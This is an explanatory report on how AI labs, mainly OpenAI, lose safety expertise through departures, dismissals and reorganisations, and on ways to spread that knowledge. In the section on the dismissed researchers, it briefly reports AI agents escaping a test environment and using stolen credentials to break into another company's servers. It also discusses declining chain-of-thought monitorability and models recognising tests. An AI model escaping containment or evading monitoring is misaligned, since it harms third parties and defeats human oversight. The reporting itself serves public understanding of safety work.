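Outsiders can use a paper's author list to track departures from a particular group instead of a whole company. A 2023 paper on Meta's Llama model had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at Meta, according to TechRepublic. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, and Zeki found that 13 of them had left DeepMind by August 2026.

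Sixteen of the authors were still at DeepMind, but Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects during the previous year. A move is less harmful than a resignation because those who stay can still answer questions. However, they may no longer be practising the skill, and the author list doesn't show whether they are.

Labs publish system cards, which report a new model's abilities and safety test results. If a card names its contributors, readers can compare it with the next one and see which names disappear, but they can't tell whether those people left the company, changed teams or just didn't work on the newer model. Readers also can't tell from the names who talked to whom. Linking everyone on a list of 100 people would produce 4,950 pairs, and most of those pairs may never have discussed anything.

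A statement of who did what is more useful, and Anthropic's workplace study has one. Saffron Huang led the project, designed and carried out the surveys, interviews and data analysis, and wrote the article. Bryan Seethor helped design the surveys and interviews and collect the data. A reader could guess from this that at least two people know how to rerun the survey. The suggested citation lists seven authors, but the statement gives individual roles for only five.

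A similar statement for a safety test could identify a task that only one person seems to have done. It wouldn't show whether a colleague could take over, because someone may have learned the method by watching or reviewing the work. It might also omit a person who ran none of the tests but whom everyone consulted when a result looked wrong.

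## Departures of safety staff from AI labs

An author list can show that someone has left a lab. For a few people, news reports and their own statements also show what they did and how they left. To judge what the lab lost, outsiders would also need to know who else could do the work, what the person handed over and what changed afterwards, but much less of this information is public.

Most known cases come from OpenAI. Higher turnover there may be part of the reason, but journalists also follow OpenAI closely, and testers who leave any lab quietly rarely make the news.

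### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he explained why he had resigned after three and a half years. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, credits him with supervising the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires.

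The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him instead as the person who wrote the reports. The difference affects how hard he would be to replace. If he wrote them alone, few colleagues may know how to produce one. If he supervised many testers and writers, his own expertise lay more in knowing whom to ask and when a draft understated a problem. It seems more likely that he supervised them, because the reports draw on tests in several specialised fields. Someone in that job probably deals with every testing group, which would make him a hub, but nobody has published a record of his contacts.

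Robinson counted himself among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, which is plausible. If OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown 97% a year throughout his time there, the rate Zeki Data estimates for 2025, the group would have become almost eleven times as large. Even if nobody had left, fewer than one in ten could have been there as long as he had, so few of his colleagues would remember the earliest of the 12 launches.

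No public account describes a handover. The framework and the reports still exist, so a successor can copy their structure, but the discussions behind them are harder to recover. The drafters presumably rejected some thresholds, and a successor who doesn't know why may bring one back in the next revision. In the seven-person example, Goran held this kind of knowledge. But Robinson didn't draft the framework alone, so somebody else at OpenAI may remember the reasons.

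Readers can use later launch reports only as a limited check on whether the work suffered. If OpenAI omitted a type of test that earlier reports had included, without explanation, readers could reasonably ask whether the people who knew how to run it had left. A report with all the usual headings would show only that OpenAI had kept the template. Staff have to judge whether the results under each heading deserve trust, and readers can't see how well the staff did this.

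OpenAI could still act on bad test results around the time Robinson left. The News International reports that in the preceding weeks the company had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models. Robinson may have contributed to those decisions, so they don't show how the company manages without him.

Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture. He wrote that AI firms aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without taking enough care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and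 security practices.

If Robinson is right about the pace, OpenAI may be losing know-how even when nobody leaves, because people who rush between launches have little time to teach or write things down. OpenAI also lost someone willing to object when he resigned. He can still object in public, but he no longer sees the evidence before a release.

### New leaders and dissolved teams

Some of the people who could answer questions from Robinson's successor may have changed jobs too. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left in 2026. WIRED reports that Heidecke joined the company in 2021 and took over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head.

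OpenAI twice had an experienced insider ready to take over, which is some of the best public evidence that a lab had a backup for a senior safety post. But promoting Jain meant that someone else had to lead Jain's former teams. The job was also getting harder, as Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

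OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganized the teams below that post. The table combines accounts from Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) and two articles that cover the 2026 changes, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Team | Its work | What happened | What became of its people |
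|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Making AI that is smarter than humans safe | Dissolved in May 2024 | Both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Policies to help the company and society prepare for powerful AI | Ended in October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Disbanded in early 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
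| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Reportedly split up by August 2026, which OpenAI denies | Specialist leaders report to Jain |

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about wording. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI answered that it had not disbanded the team and had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI. The Next Web pointed out that this reply is consistent with the arrangement it had described.

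Moving people to other teams keeps the lab's coverage complete but may reduce connectivity. If the biology and cybersecurity testers used to share an office and now work for different managers, a trick that one group discovers may take longer to reach the other. But a tester who joins a product team may pass knowledge on to new colleagues. The reports don't show which effect was larger.

The changes also make it hard to trace which team took over from which. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo says it seems to have been. But Platformer describes the later team as promoting the company's mission, which is quite different from technical research on controlling advanced AI. Because both names include "alignment", a reader might wrongly conclude that the same know-how had passed from one team to the other.

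Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list of people who left includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. The people listed held quite different jobs, so the list doesn't show that OpenAI repeatedly lost the same knowledge.

### Three researchers dismissed in the same week

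Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Reports seem to disagree about the date because they describe different events. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. 爱范儿 dates that report to 2 October, perhaps because of the time difference with China. The three published a letter on 8 October and OpenAI responded on the 9th, so some readers of that day's news may have thought the dismissals had just happened.

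In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI fired them "last week". Based on the letter and the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI most likely fired them between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October.

Two of the three had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to examine the incident.

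Two of them also worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The table lists what the letter and Forlini's article show about each person's work and who shared it.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Signs that someone else knew the work |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's newest models; technical contact for METR; co-wrote the safety strategy | Balesni also worked on monitorability and on the incident; the strategy had other authors |
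| Balesni | Tested whether models behave as intended; worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | Korbak worked on monitorability; Balesni had discussed the commitments with executives and board members |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | At least one other person led the programme |

So each had colleagues who knew part of the work. But Korbak's and Balesni's work overlapped, and a manager who had counted them as each other's backup on monitorability would have lost both in one week. The earlier arithmetic for joint departures covers this situation. Others at OpenAI may still have been able to study monitorability, since the subject mattered to the whole company and its leaders discussed it in public.

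The dismissals were abrupt. Korbak said he was called into a meeting with the head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He is unlikely to have had time that day to explain unfinished work to a successor. OpenAI chose the date, so it could have arranged in advance for someone to take over his work, but neither side has described any handover.

Much of what Korbak knew about the Hugging Face incident is probably written down. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month before the dismissals. Some of the knowledge is also held outside OpenAI by the METR staff who worked on the investigation.

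The search for the cause of the drop in monitorability may have been more vulnerable to staff departures, because a successor could repeat failed attempts that nobody had recorded. Korbak and his colleagues don't say in the letter whether they found the cause or what notes they left.

Korbak and Balesni were also brokers. Korbak connected OpenAI's engineers with METR, and Balesni connected OpenAI with other companies. OpenAI could give the same tasks to someone else within days. But Korbak and his colleagues wrote that close communication with outsiders had been essential to building trust during the investigation. A new contact can't inherit that trust. Emil's successor in the seven-person group had the same problem.

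### Why OpenAI dismissed them

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it hasn't published the details.

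Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

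In the letter, the three also denied two rumours. They wrote that they were not the source for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that might make models harder to monitor, and that the article had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques. They also wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them an allegation about a shared board-level memo.

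These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have sent METR something that a policy prohibited while believing his job required it. The three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, which would make such a misunderstanding more likely. But outsiders can't tell whether this happened without knowing what information OpenAI meant. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and left OpenAI in July, argued in a post quoted by 爱范儿 that the type of information matters a great deal when a company takes such a serious and potentially harmful step. He doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret.

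The dispute has a precedent in OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team. The company's main stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that a memo he had written about its security was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. In both cases, the dismissed staff considered contact with outside researchers part of safety work, while the company considered it a breach of confidence.

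### Whether the dismissals made colleagues afraid to speak

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and what people at OpenAI were saying about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they aren't breaking it themselves. Wang warned in a post that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

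This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The people who report it had just lost their jobs and have an interest in showing that OpenAI was wrong. They also no longer worked there, so they must have relied on what colleagues told them. Nobody has published a survey of staff from before and after the dismissals. Forlini writes that the controversy seems to have continued inside OpenAI, which suggests at least some employees were still willing to discuss it, though perhaps only among themselves.

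*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition about controlling the speed of AI development, provides a rough baseline. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, so many staff were evidently comfortable taking a position on safety before the dismissals. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would support the claim, although the petition's wording or events in the industry could also explain the drop.

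Fear could keep a lab from making full use of its safety know-how even if no one else left. If an evaluator distrusts a test result but keeps quiet, the lab will make the same decision it would have made without the evaluator. Junior colleagues also miss a chance to learn how experienced people judge doubtful evidence.

OpenAI, on the other hand, said that it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". If managers expect staff to mishandle secrets, they may share each secret with fewer people, leaving fewer people able to learn one another's work. Strict confidentiality rules could therefore help knowledge spread inside a lab, provided that staff know what the rules are. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to provide such clarity by setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

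They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. If OpenAI keeps the promise, some people outside the company will continue to learn how it tests its models and will keep that knowledge when its staff resign.

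### Moves between labs and evaluators

Some safety researchers have taken their know-how to organisations that check the labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google to join METR. Because METR examines models from more than one company, other labs may benefit from the two researchers' skills.

Confidentiality agreements limit how much of this knowledge former staff can use. They typically cover an employer's unpublished results, code and plans, but not a person's general skill. This boundary is hard to apply to tacit knowledge. Suppose a researcher learned from an unpublished failure at one lab that a certain kind of test gives falsely reassuring scores. After moving to an evaluator, the researcher can examine such scores more closely in other companies' models, but may not be free to tell colleagues why. Colleagues who don't know the reason can't easily judge when to distrust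 the scores.

The three people OpenAI dismissed had earlier joined it from other organisations. Korbak came from Anthropic. Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent organisation that studies whether AI models pursue goals of their own, and was among the first to notice that models were starting to recognise when someone was testing them. OpenAI had therefore gained know-how that other organisations had helped to develop, which a count of its departures alone would not show.

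People can also take their knowledge out of the field. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter about several interconnected crises and the pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Unless he returns, the whole field loses whatever he had not taught or written down, whereas Benton's skill is still in use at METR.

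The attention a resignation attracts is a poor guide to the knowledge lost. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic in September 2026 had 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had not been on the safety staff. His warnings may have influenced the public debate, but they are not evidence that he knew how to run a safety test.

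### The Superalignment team

The best-known group of departures was from OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Having extra people with the same skill protects a lab least when they have a common reason to leave, as Leike's colleagues did if they shared his view.

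OpenAI quickly gave Leike's responsibilities to an insider, its co-founder John Schulman. About three months later, in August, Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival that Leike had joined in May. When OpenAI later needed a new head of safety systems, it again found an insider quickly.

In August, Fortune (2024) named Schulman and seven other researchers who had left since the resignations in May, among them Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. With Sutskever and Leike, that makes ten people in about three and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the resignations had decimated the staff who worked on preventing catastrophic harm from future AI. Not all of the ten were on the Superalignment team, and the list doesn't show how many shared a particular skill.

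Some of the team's research continued elsewhere. In December 2023, the team had published experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's Claude agents worked on the same question in the experiment the company published in April 2026. This shows that a line of research can survive the end of a team, but it is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge moved with Leike and the others. Researchers who had never met the team could have continued the work from the published paper.

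Less is known about what safety expertise remained at OpenAI. The company still had safety staff, including Heidecke, and it later recruited people such as Balesni and Korbak to study how models misbehave and whether people can monitor them. It may have recovered some of the lost expertise through these hires, or it may have hired for different skills because the models and their problems had changed. Either way, a later safety report would not show how long the company had gone without someone who could do a particular job.

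### No documented loss of a specific skill

None of these cases documents a lab losing a specific piece of safety know-how. No lab has reported a test that its remaining staff couldn't run, a method that they tried again because nobody remembered it had failed, or a release that a former colleague would have stopped. The cases show that only a few people held important roles, and that people who did related work sometimes left within weeks or days of one another.

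A lab would have little reason to disclose a loss of tacit safety knowledge, and a former employee might break a confidentiality agreement by describing it. The lab might not know about the loss, because a badly run safety test can go unnoticed.

The lack of a documented loss would also be expected if colleagues had taken over most of the departed staff's work. OpenAI cancelled a model over safety problems more than two years after the leaders of Superalignment left, so it evidently still had people who could find serious problems and managers who would act on them. But no public account of any of these cases compares what a lab's staff could do before and after the departures.

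## Ways of spreading knowledge and how well they have been tested

A lab can arrange for staff to learn each other's work before anyone leaves. Researchers have proposed doing this by choosing who gets which tasks and who reviews which code, and nuclear power companies have a method for deciding whose knowledge to preserve first. These ideas are sensible, but most of the evidence that they reduce knowledge loss comes from simulations or from the people who use them.

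### Assigning tasks to spread knowledge

Ten years before Licorish and MacDonell suggested assigning tasks differently, Amrit (2005), in *Application of Social Network Theory to Software Development*, proposed studying task assignment through a team's social network. Amrit compared the networks of four teams of master's students, working together from the Netherlands and India, with how each team's members had divided the tasks. The patterns suggested hypotheses for later studies, but Amrit didn't test the effect of reassigning tasks.

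In a conference abstract for a doctoral project at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Clarke (2025) proposes using network analysis to assign tasks in ways that improve a team's communication. The fuller plan, *Improving Software Team Communication Through Social Interventions in Project Management Tools* (Clarke, 2025), describes features in the software that student teams use to organise their work. These might encourage students to program with each teammate in turn, or give quiet members a part in important work.

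In *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks*, Clarke, Mitrović and Gilson (2025) studied 77 students in ten teams. For every possible group of three teammates, they counted how many of the three pairs had exchanged messages. Teams with more groups in which only one pair had exchanged messages tended to get lower marks (a correlation of −0.30). Clarke and colleagues suggest that some students were working with one partner and sharing little with anyone else. If so, a lab that makes two testers each other's backup should check that they still talk to the rest of the team.

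The correlation may be a coincidence, though. It was the only significant one of 16 in the main analysis, and about one in 16 would pass the usual test by chance. It strengthened to −0.42 after Clarke and colleagues excluded two unusual teams, but they chose the exclusions after seeing the first results.

Clarke planned to give the new features to students in the second half of 2025. No results seem to be public. The plan is to measure communication and performance, not what a team can still do after someone leaves, so even a clear success would not show whether the features reduce knowledge loss. No known trial has shown that assigning tasks differently reduces this loss.

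### Choosing code reviewers who will learn something

More research exists on a smaller measure, which is to choose code reviewers who have something to learn from the change they review. Many software projects already require a colleague to review each change before it goes in, so this can spread knowledge with fairly little extra work.

Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, developed a program called Sofia that recommends such reviewers. When a change touches a file that very few people know, Sofia scores each candidate as follows:

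score = learning × retention

Learning is the share of the changed files that the candidate doesn't yet know. Retention is a rough guide to whether the candidate will stay. It equals the candidate's share of all contributions to the project in the past year, multiplied by the share of months in which the candidate was active.

Suppose a change touches four files. The numbers in the table are invented.

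| Candidate | Files already known | Learning | Share of contributions | Months active | Retention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 4 of 4 | 0 | 20% | 12 of 12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ivo | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 10% | 12 of 12 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Jun | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 4% | 6 of 12 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Hana would probably give the best review but would learn nothing from it. Ivo and Jun would learn the same amount, but the Sofia program scores Ivo higher and recommends Ivo, who seems more likely to stay. If enough people already know all four files, Sofia ignores this score and recommends an expert. The guide to Sofia suggests that teams add a learner to the expert reviewers rather than replacing an expert.

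Mirsaeedi and Rigby tested the rule by replaying the history of real projects. For each past change, they replaced one of the actual reviewers with the person the rule recommended, then updated the record of who knew which files. They counted a file as at risk if at most one current developer knew it, and compared the number of at-risk files with the number in the real history.

Assigning every review to learners who were likely to stay reduced the number of files at risk by 29%, but it also reduced the reviewers' expertise by 26%, which Mirsaeedi and Rigby considered unacceptable. Sofia reduced the number of files at risk by 28% and raised expertise by 6%, with almost no change in the core developers' workload. Expertise could rise because the projects hadn't always chosen the best expert, so Sofia improved on their choices whenever no file was at risk. An older approach of sending each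 review to the people who owned the files increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%, because the same few people kept getting the reviews.

In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) re-tested Sofia on five projects. They also built a version that gives priority to experts with few reviews waiting. This version also cut the files at risk by 28%, raised expertise by 3% and reduced the concentration of reviewing work by 12%.

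These results depend on counting everyone who has reviewed a file as knowing it. A file that only Hana knows therefore stops counting as at risk once Ivo reviews a change to it, even if Ivo skims the change and approves it. The 28% figure is evidence that the rule spreads reviews to the files that need them, but it doesn't measure whether the new reviewers could take over. The IBM study had the same problem with comments.

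People may also ignore the recommendations. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) tested a related system at Meta that favoured reviewers who had recently spent less time on reviews. In a replay of 1.2 million past reviews, the workload of the top recommended reviewer fell by 73%. In a live randomised trial with 28,000 people submitting code changes, it fell by only 18%. They picked the top recommendation for 20% of changes, down from 30%, because they passed over reviewers who lacked the experience and chose someone further down the list.

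The Meta trial didn't measure how far knowledge spread, but authors in a hurry would probably also pass over reviewers suggested so they could learn the code. If Sofia's benefit shrank in the same proportion, its 28% reduction in files at risk would become about 7%. This is only a rough warning, because the trial measured workload rather than files at risk.

A project can also add a reviewer instead of replacing one. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, another simulation, compares a cautious rule with an aggressive one. For every 1,000 proposed changes, the cautious rule adds 19 reviews and cuts the number of files at risk by 42%, while the aggressive rule adds 166 reviews and cuts it by 82%. The first 19 reviews therefore reduce risk by about 2.2 percentage points each, compared with about 0.27 for each of the next 147. The earlier arithmetic for a lab with 40 skills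 showed similar diminishing returns.

A safety team could use the same idea without software. If only one person has run a certain kind of test, the manager could ask a colleague, preferably someone likely to stay, to check the next set of results. So that the colleague learns more than a hurried reviewer would, the manager could ask them to write down their judgement of the results before the expert gives one.

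Sofia's method for predicting who will stay would work less well in a lab. Past activity may indicate which volunteers are losing interest in an open-source project, but it would have given OpenAI little warning that Korbak and Balesni would leave in the same week.

### How nuclear plants decide whose knowledge to save first

Nuclear power companies faced a large and predictable loss of experienced staff. In 2002, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, introduced a method for retaining critical knowledge in its nuclear division. *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006) reports that about 35% of the workforce had retired in the previous six years, and that another 35% would be eligible to retire within five.

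TVA rates each employee from 1 to 5 on both how soon they are likely to retire and how hard they would be to replace, then multiplies the two ratings.

| Rating | Expected retirement | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This financial year or next | Critical, undocumented knowledge; three to five years to train someone; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year | Critical knowledge, with some documentation or a few others who have it; two to four years |
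| 3 | Fourth year | Documented knowledge, or colleagues have it; one to two years |
| 2 | Fifth year | Up-to-date procedures exist; less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common knowledge; new hires need little training |

A score of 20 to 25 means that immediate action is needed. Managers rate how hard replacement would be, and employees report when they plan to retire. TVA has asked employees for this date since 1999 in a voluntary questionnaire, which about 80% complete. TVA believes employees increasingly understand that it uses their answers for planning and not for decisions about individuals.

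This example applies the method to an invented post at an AI lab. Priya decides whether tests of a model's hacking ability have revealed the full extent of that ability. Nobody else can do this, and Priya has written little down, so the difficulty of replacement is rated 5. The lab expects Priya to leave in about three years, in the fourth financial year, so the expected departure is rated 3.

| Situation | Likelihood of departure | Difficulty of replacement | Score |
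|---|---|---|---|
| Priya expects to stay three years | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Priya is considering a rival's offer | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Same offer, but a colleague can now run the tests and needs help only with unusual results | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The lab can't do much about the first rating once a rival has made an offer, but it can lower the second rating by training a colleague. The training takes months, so the lab would have to start while the score was still 15.

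A bigger problem is that retirement is much easier to foresee than resignation. Suppose Priya has an 18% chance of leaving each year, the rate calculated earlier for OpenAI from SignalFire's figures. The average wait until Priya leaves would be 1/0.18, or about five and a half years, which would earn a rating of 1 and a total score of only 5. Someone with common skills who is about to retire would get the same score, even though the lab would have an 18% chance of losing Priya, its only expert, within a year.

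Asking staff about their plans would help an AI lab less than it helps TVA, because people rarely tell an employer that they are looking for another job, and nobody can report a dismissal in advance. A lab would do better to find a backup for every post with a replacement rating of 5, however settled the person seems, and use the likelihood of departure only to decide which posts to cover first.

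TVA's method has spread through the industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) includes case studies from plants and companies in five countries. It recommends assessing the organisation's competences as well as individual employees, because individual scores can miss the risk that several people who share a skill might all leave. *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024), from the South African electricity company Eskom, also covers knowledge that outside suppliers might lose. An AI lab that relies on outside evaluators may need to do the same.

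The IAEA considers the method proven useful at a number of plants, but its guide draws on the experience of the companies that run those plants. The first author of *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) had also worked at TVA for 26 years. People who use a method know its practical problems, but they can't easily tell what would have happened without it. There seems to be no study comparing plants that adopted the method with similar plants that didn't.

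### Rotation, paired work, records and exit interviews

Once a lab knows whose knowledge it could lose, it has to choose how to pass it on. The table compares four common practices using Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Few safety skills are physical, so the middle column covers any skill learned mainly through practice. The entries are inferences from the cases in earlier sections, not the results of a trial.

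| Practice | Relational: things people could say but haven't | Practised skill | Collective: a group's shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation | Good, because the newcomer finds out what is missing | Good if the stay is long enough | Good for the newcomer, but it can break up the old group |
| Paired work | Very good | Very good | Partial, because the learner sees one colleague's share of it |
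| Written decision records | Good for reasons and failed attempts | Very poor | Poor |
| Exit interviews | Limited to what someone thinks to ask or mention | Very poor | Very poor |

Paired work is the best choice for a skill like Priya's. None of the laser builders Collins studied succeeded from written sources alone, and two people looking at the same transcript can discuss details that neither would have put in a manual. But paired work is slow, and a colleague who learns only from Priya may miss the same kinds of failure that Priya misses.

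Rotation gives a learner several teachers. It also shows whether the learner can do the job, since the expert is no longer doing it. But a three-month stay may take a tester away from a team without producing another competent one.

A written record of Goran's dropped training choice would need to cover what the team tried, what went wrong, why they stopped and what would justify trying again. An AI assistant could draft most of this from the team's messages and test results, but someone who was there should check the reasons. The record is only useful if a later team finds it, so it belongs next to the code it explains.

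Exit interviews take little effort, but they come at a bad time. Someone who is leaving may be angry, busy or already bound by a new employer's interests, and someone being escorted out of the building won't give an interview at all. An interview would probably go better if the successor tried the work before asking the questions, which requires the successor and the departing employee to overlap at the lab for some time.

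Zähl, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Effectiveness of Social Debt Mitigation Measures*, asked 23 people to rate, from 1 to 5, possible remedies for a team that depended on one engineer's knowledge. Structured sessions in which the engineer teaches colleagues scored highest, at 4.22. A rule against single owners and a short documentation drive both scored 4.00, programming in pairs or groups scored 3.87, and rotation tied for last at 3.39.

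The ranking is weak evidence about what works, because the raters were mostly students and people early in their careers, giving opinions about an imaginary team. The gap between teaching sessions and rotation was no longer statistically significant after Zähl and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, the low score for rotation suggests that a manager who introduced it might meet resistance.

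### The costs of a second holder

Teaching takes time from the people with the least to spare, such as the two who resolved nearly all the tasks in IBM's team P6. Whether it is worth the time depends on how much work the lab would need to recover a lost skill. In the earlier model, ten skills were each held by only one person, and teaching each to a second person prevented 1.6 losses a year. If each skill takes a week of both people's time, the lessons take 20 person-weeks. They save time overall within a year if recovering a lost skill would take more than 12.5 person-weeks (20/1.6). Recovering Fogbank took a whole plant about two years, and a lab may never recover some kinds of judgement.

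This calculation treats every week as equally valuable. A week of Priya's time just before a release may be worth several in a quieter month, and according to Robinson, OpenAI has few quiet months. Such a lab could still have a colleague sit in on work Priya has to do anyway, as happens in code review. Even so, a team that never has time to teach may have too few people.

Labs also restrict who can see their most sensitive work, for good reason. Someone who knows how to draw out a model's full hacking ability could misuse that knowledge or leak it. Sharing it with another person makes a leak more likely but makes the lab less likely to lose the knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who has the knowledge has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year and, as before, a 20% chance of leaving.

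| Holders | Chance of losing the skill | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 1.0% |
| Two | 4% | 2.0% |
| Three | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Four | 0.16% | 3.9% |

If a leak would do as much harm as a loss, the lab should train three people. The third reduces the chance of loss by 3.2 percentage points and adds about one point to the chance of a leak, while a fourth would add more risk than they removed. If a leak would be ten times as harmful as a loss, the lab should stop at two. A single holder is best only if a leak would be more than about 16 times as harmful. A lab with good reason to keep knowledge from most of its staff should therefore usually still have a backup.

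The lab can reduce the conflict further by choosing a backup who already has access to similar secrets. It can also teach the skill without sharing the secret. A colleague could learn to spot misleading scores by studying an older, less dangerous model, and get access to the newest one only if Priya left. Some safety knowledge needs little protection, because a rival that learned to recognise a broken safety test would probably become safer.

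A backup who never does the work will gradually lose the ability to do it. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) presents a tool that shows which parts of a program depend on very few developers. To account for this loss, the tool subtracts 0.194 × ln(1 + days) from a developer's knowledge score for a file, where "days" is the time since the developer last changed it. After a year the penalty is about 1.15, roughly three times the 0.36 that a developer gains for creating the file. The formula concerns code, and nobody has measured how fast people lose the skill of judging safety tests.

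American nuclear regulators require licensed reactor operators to show that their skills are current. To stay on active status, an operator has to work "a minimum of seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter". An AI lab could ask the backup to run every fourth test while the expert only checks the result. This would take little extra time, and the lab would find any gaps in the backup's knowledge while the expert was still there to fill them.

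### Whether any rule requires a backup

US regulations set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a nuclear plant, so a plant can't rely on a single person who knows how to run its control room. No comparable rule seems to exist for the safety staff of AI labs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring labs to spread safety knowledge among staff. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate resources, including "human resources" and "access to information and knowledge". A regulator could argue that a team with one irreplaceable tester lacks adequate human resources. But a lab could also satisfy the wording by giving that tester a large budget and full access to the model, because it doesn't require anyone else to be able to do the job.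 The code is also voluntary, though it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

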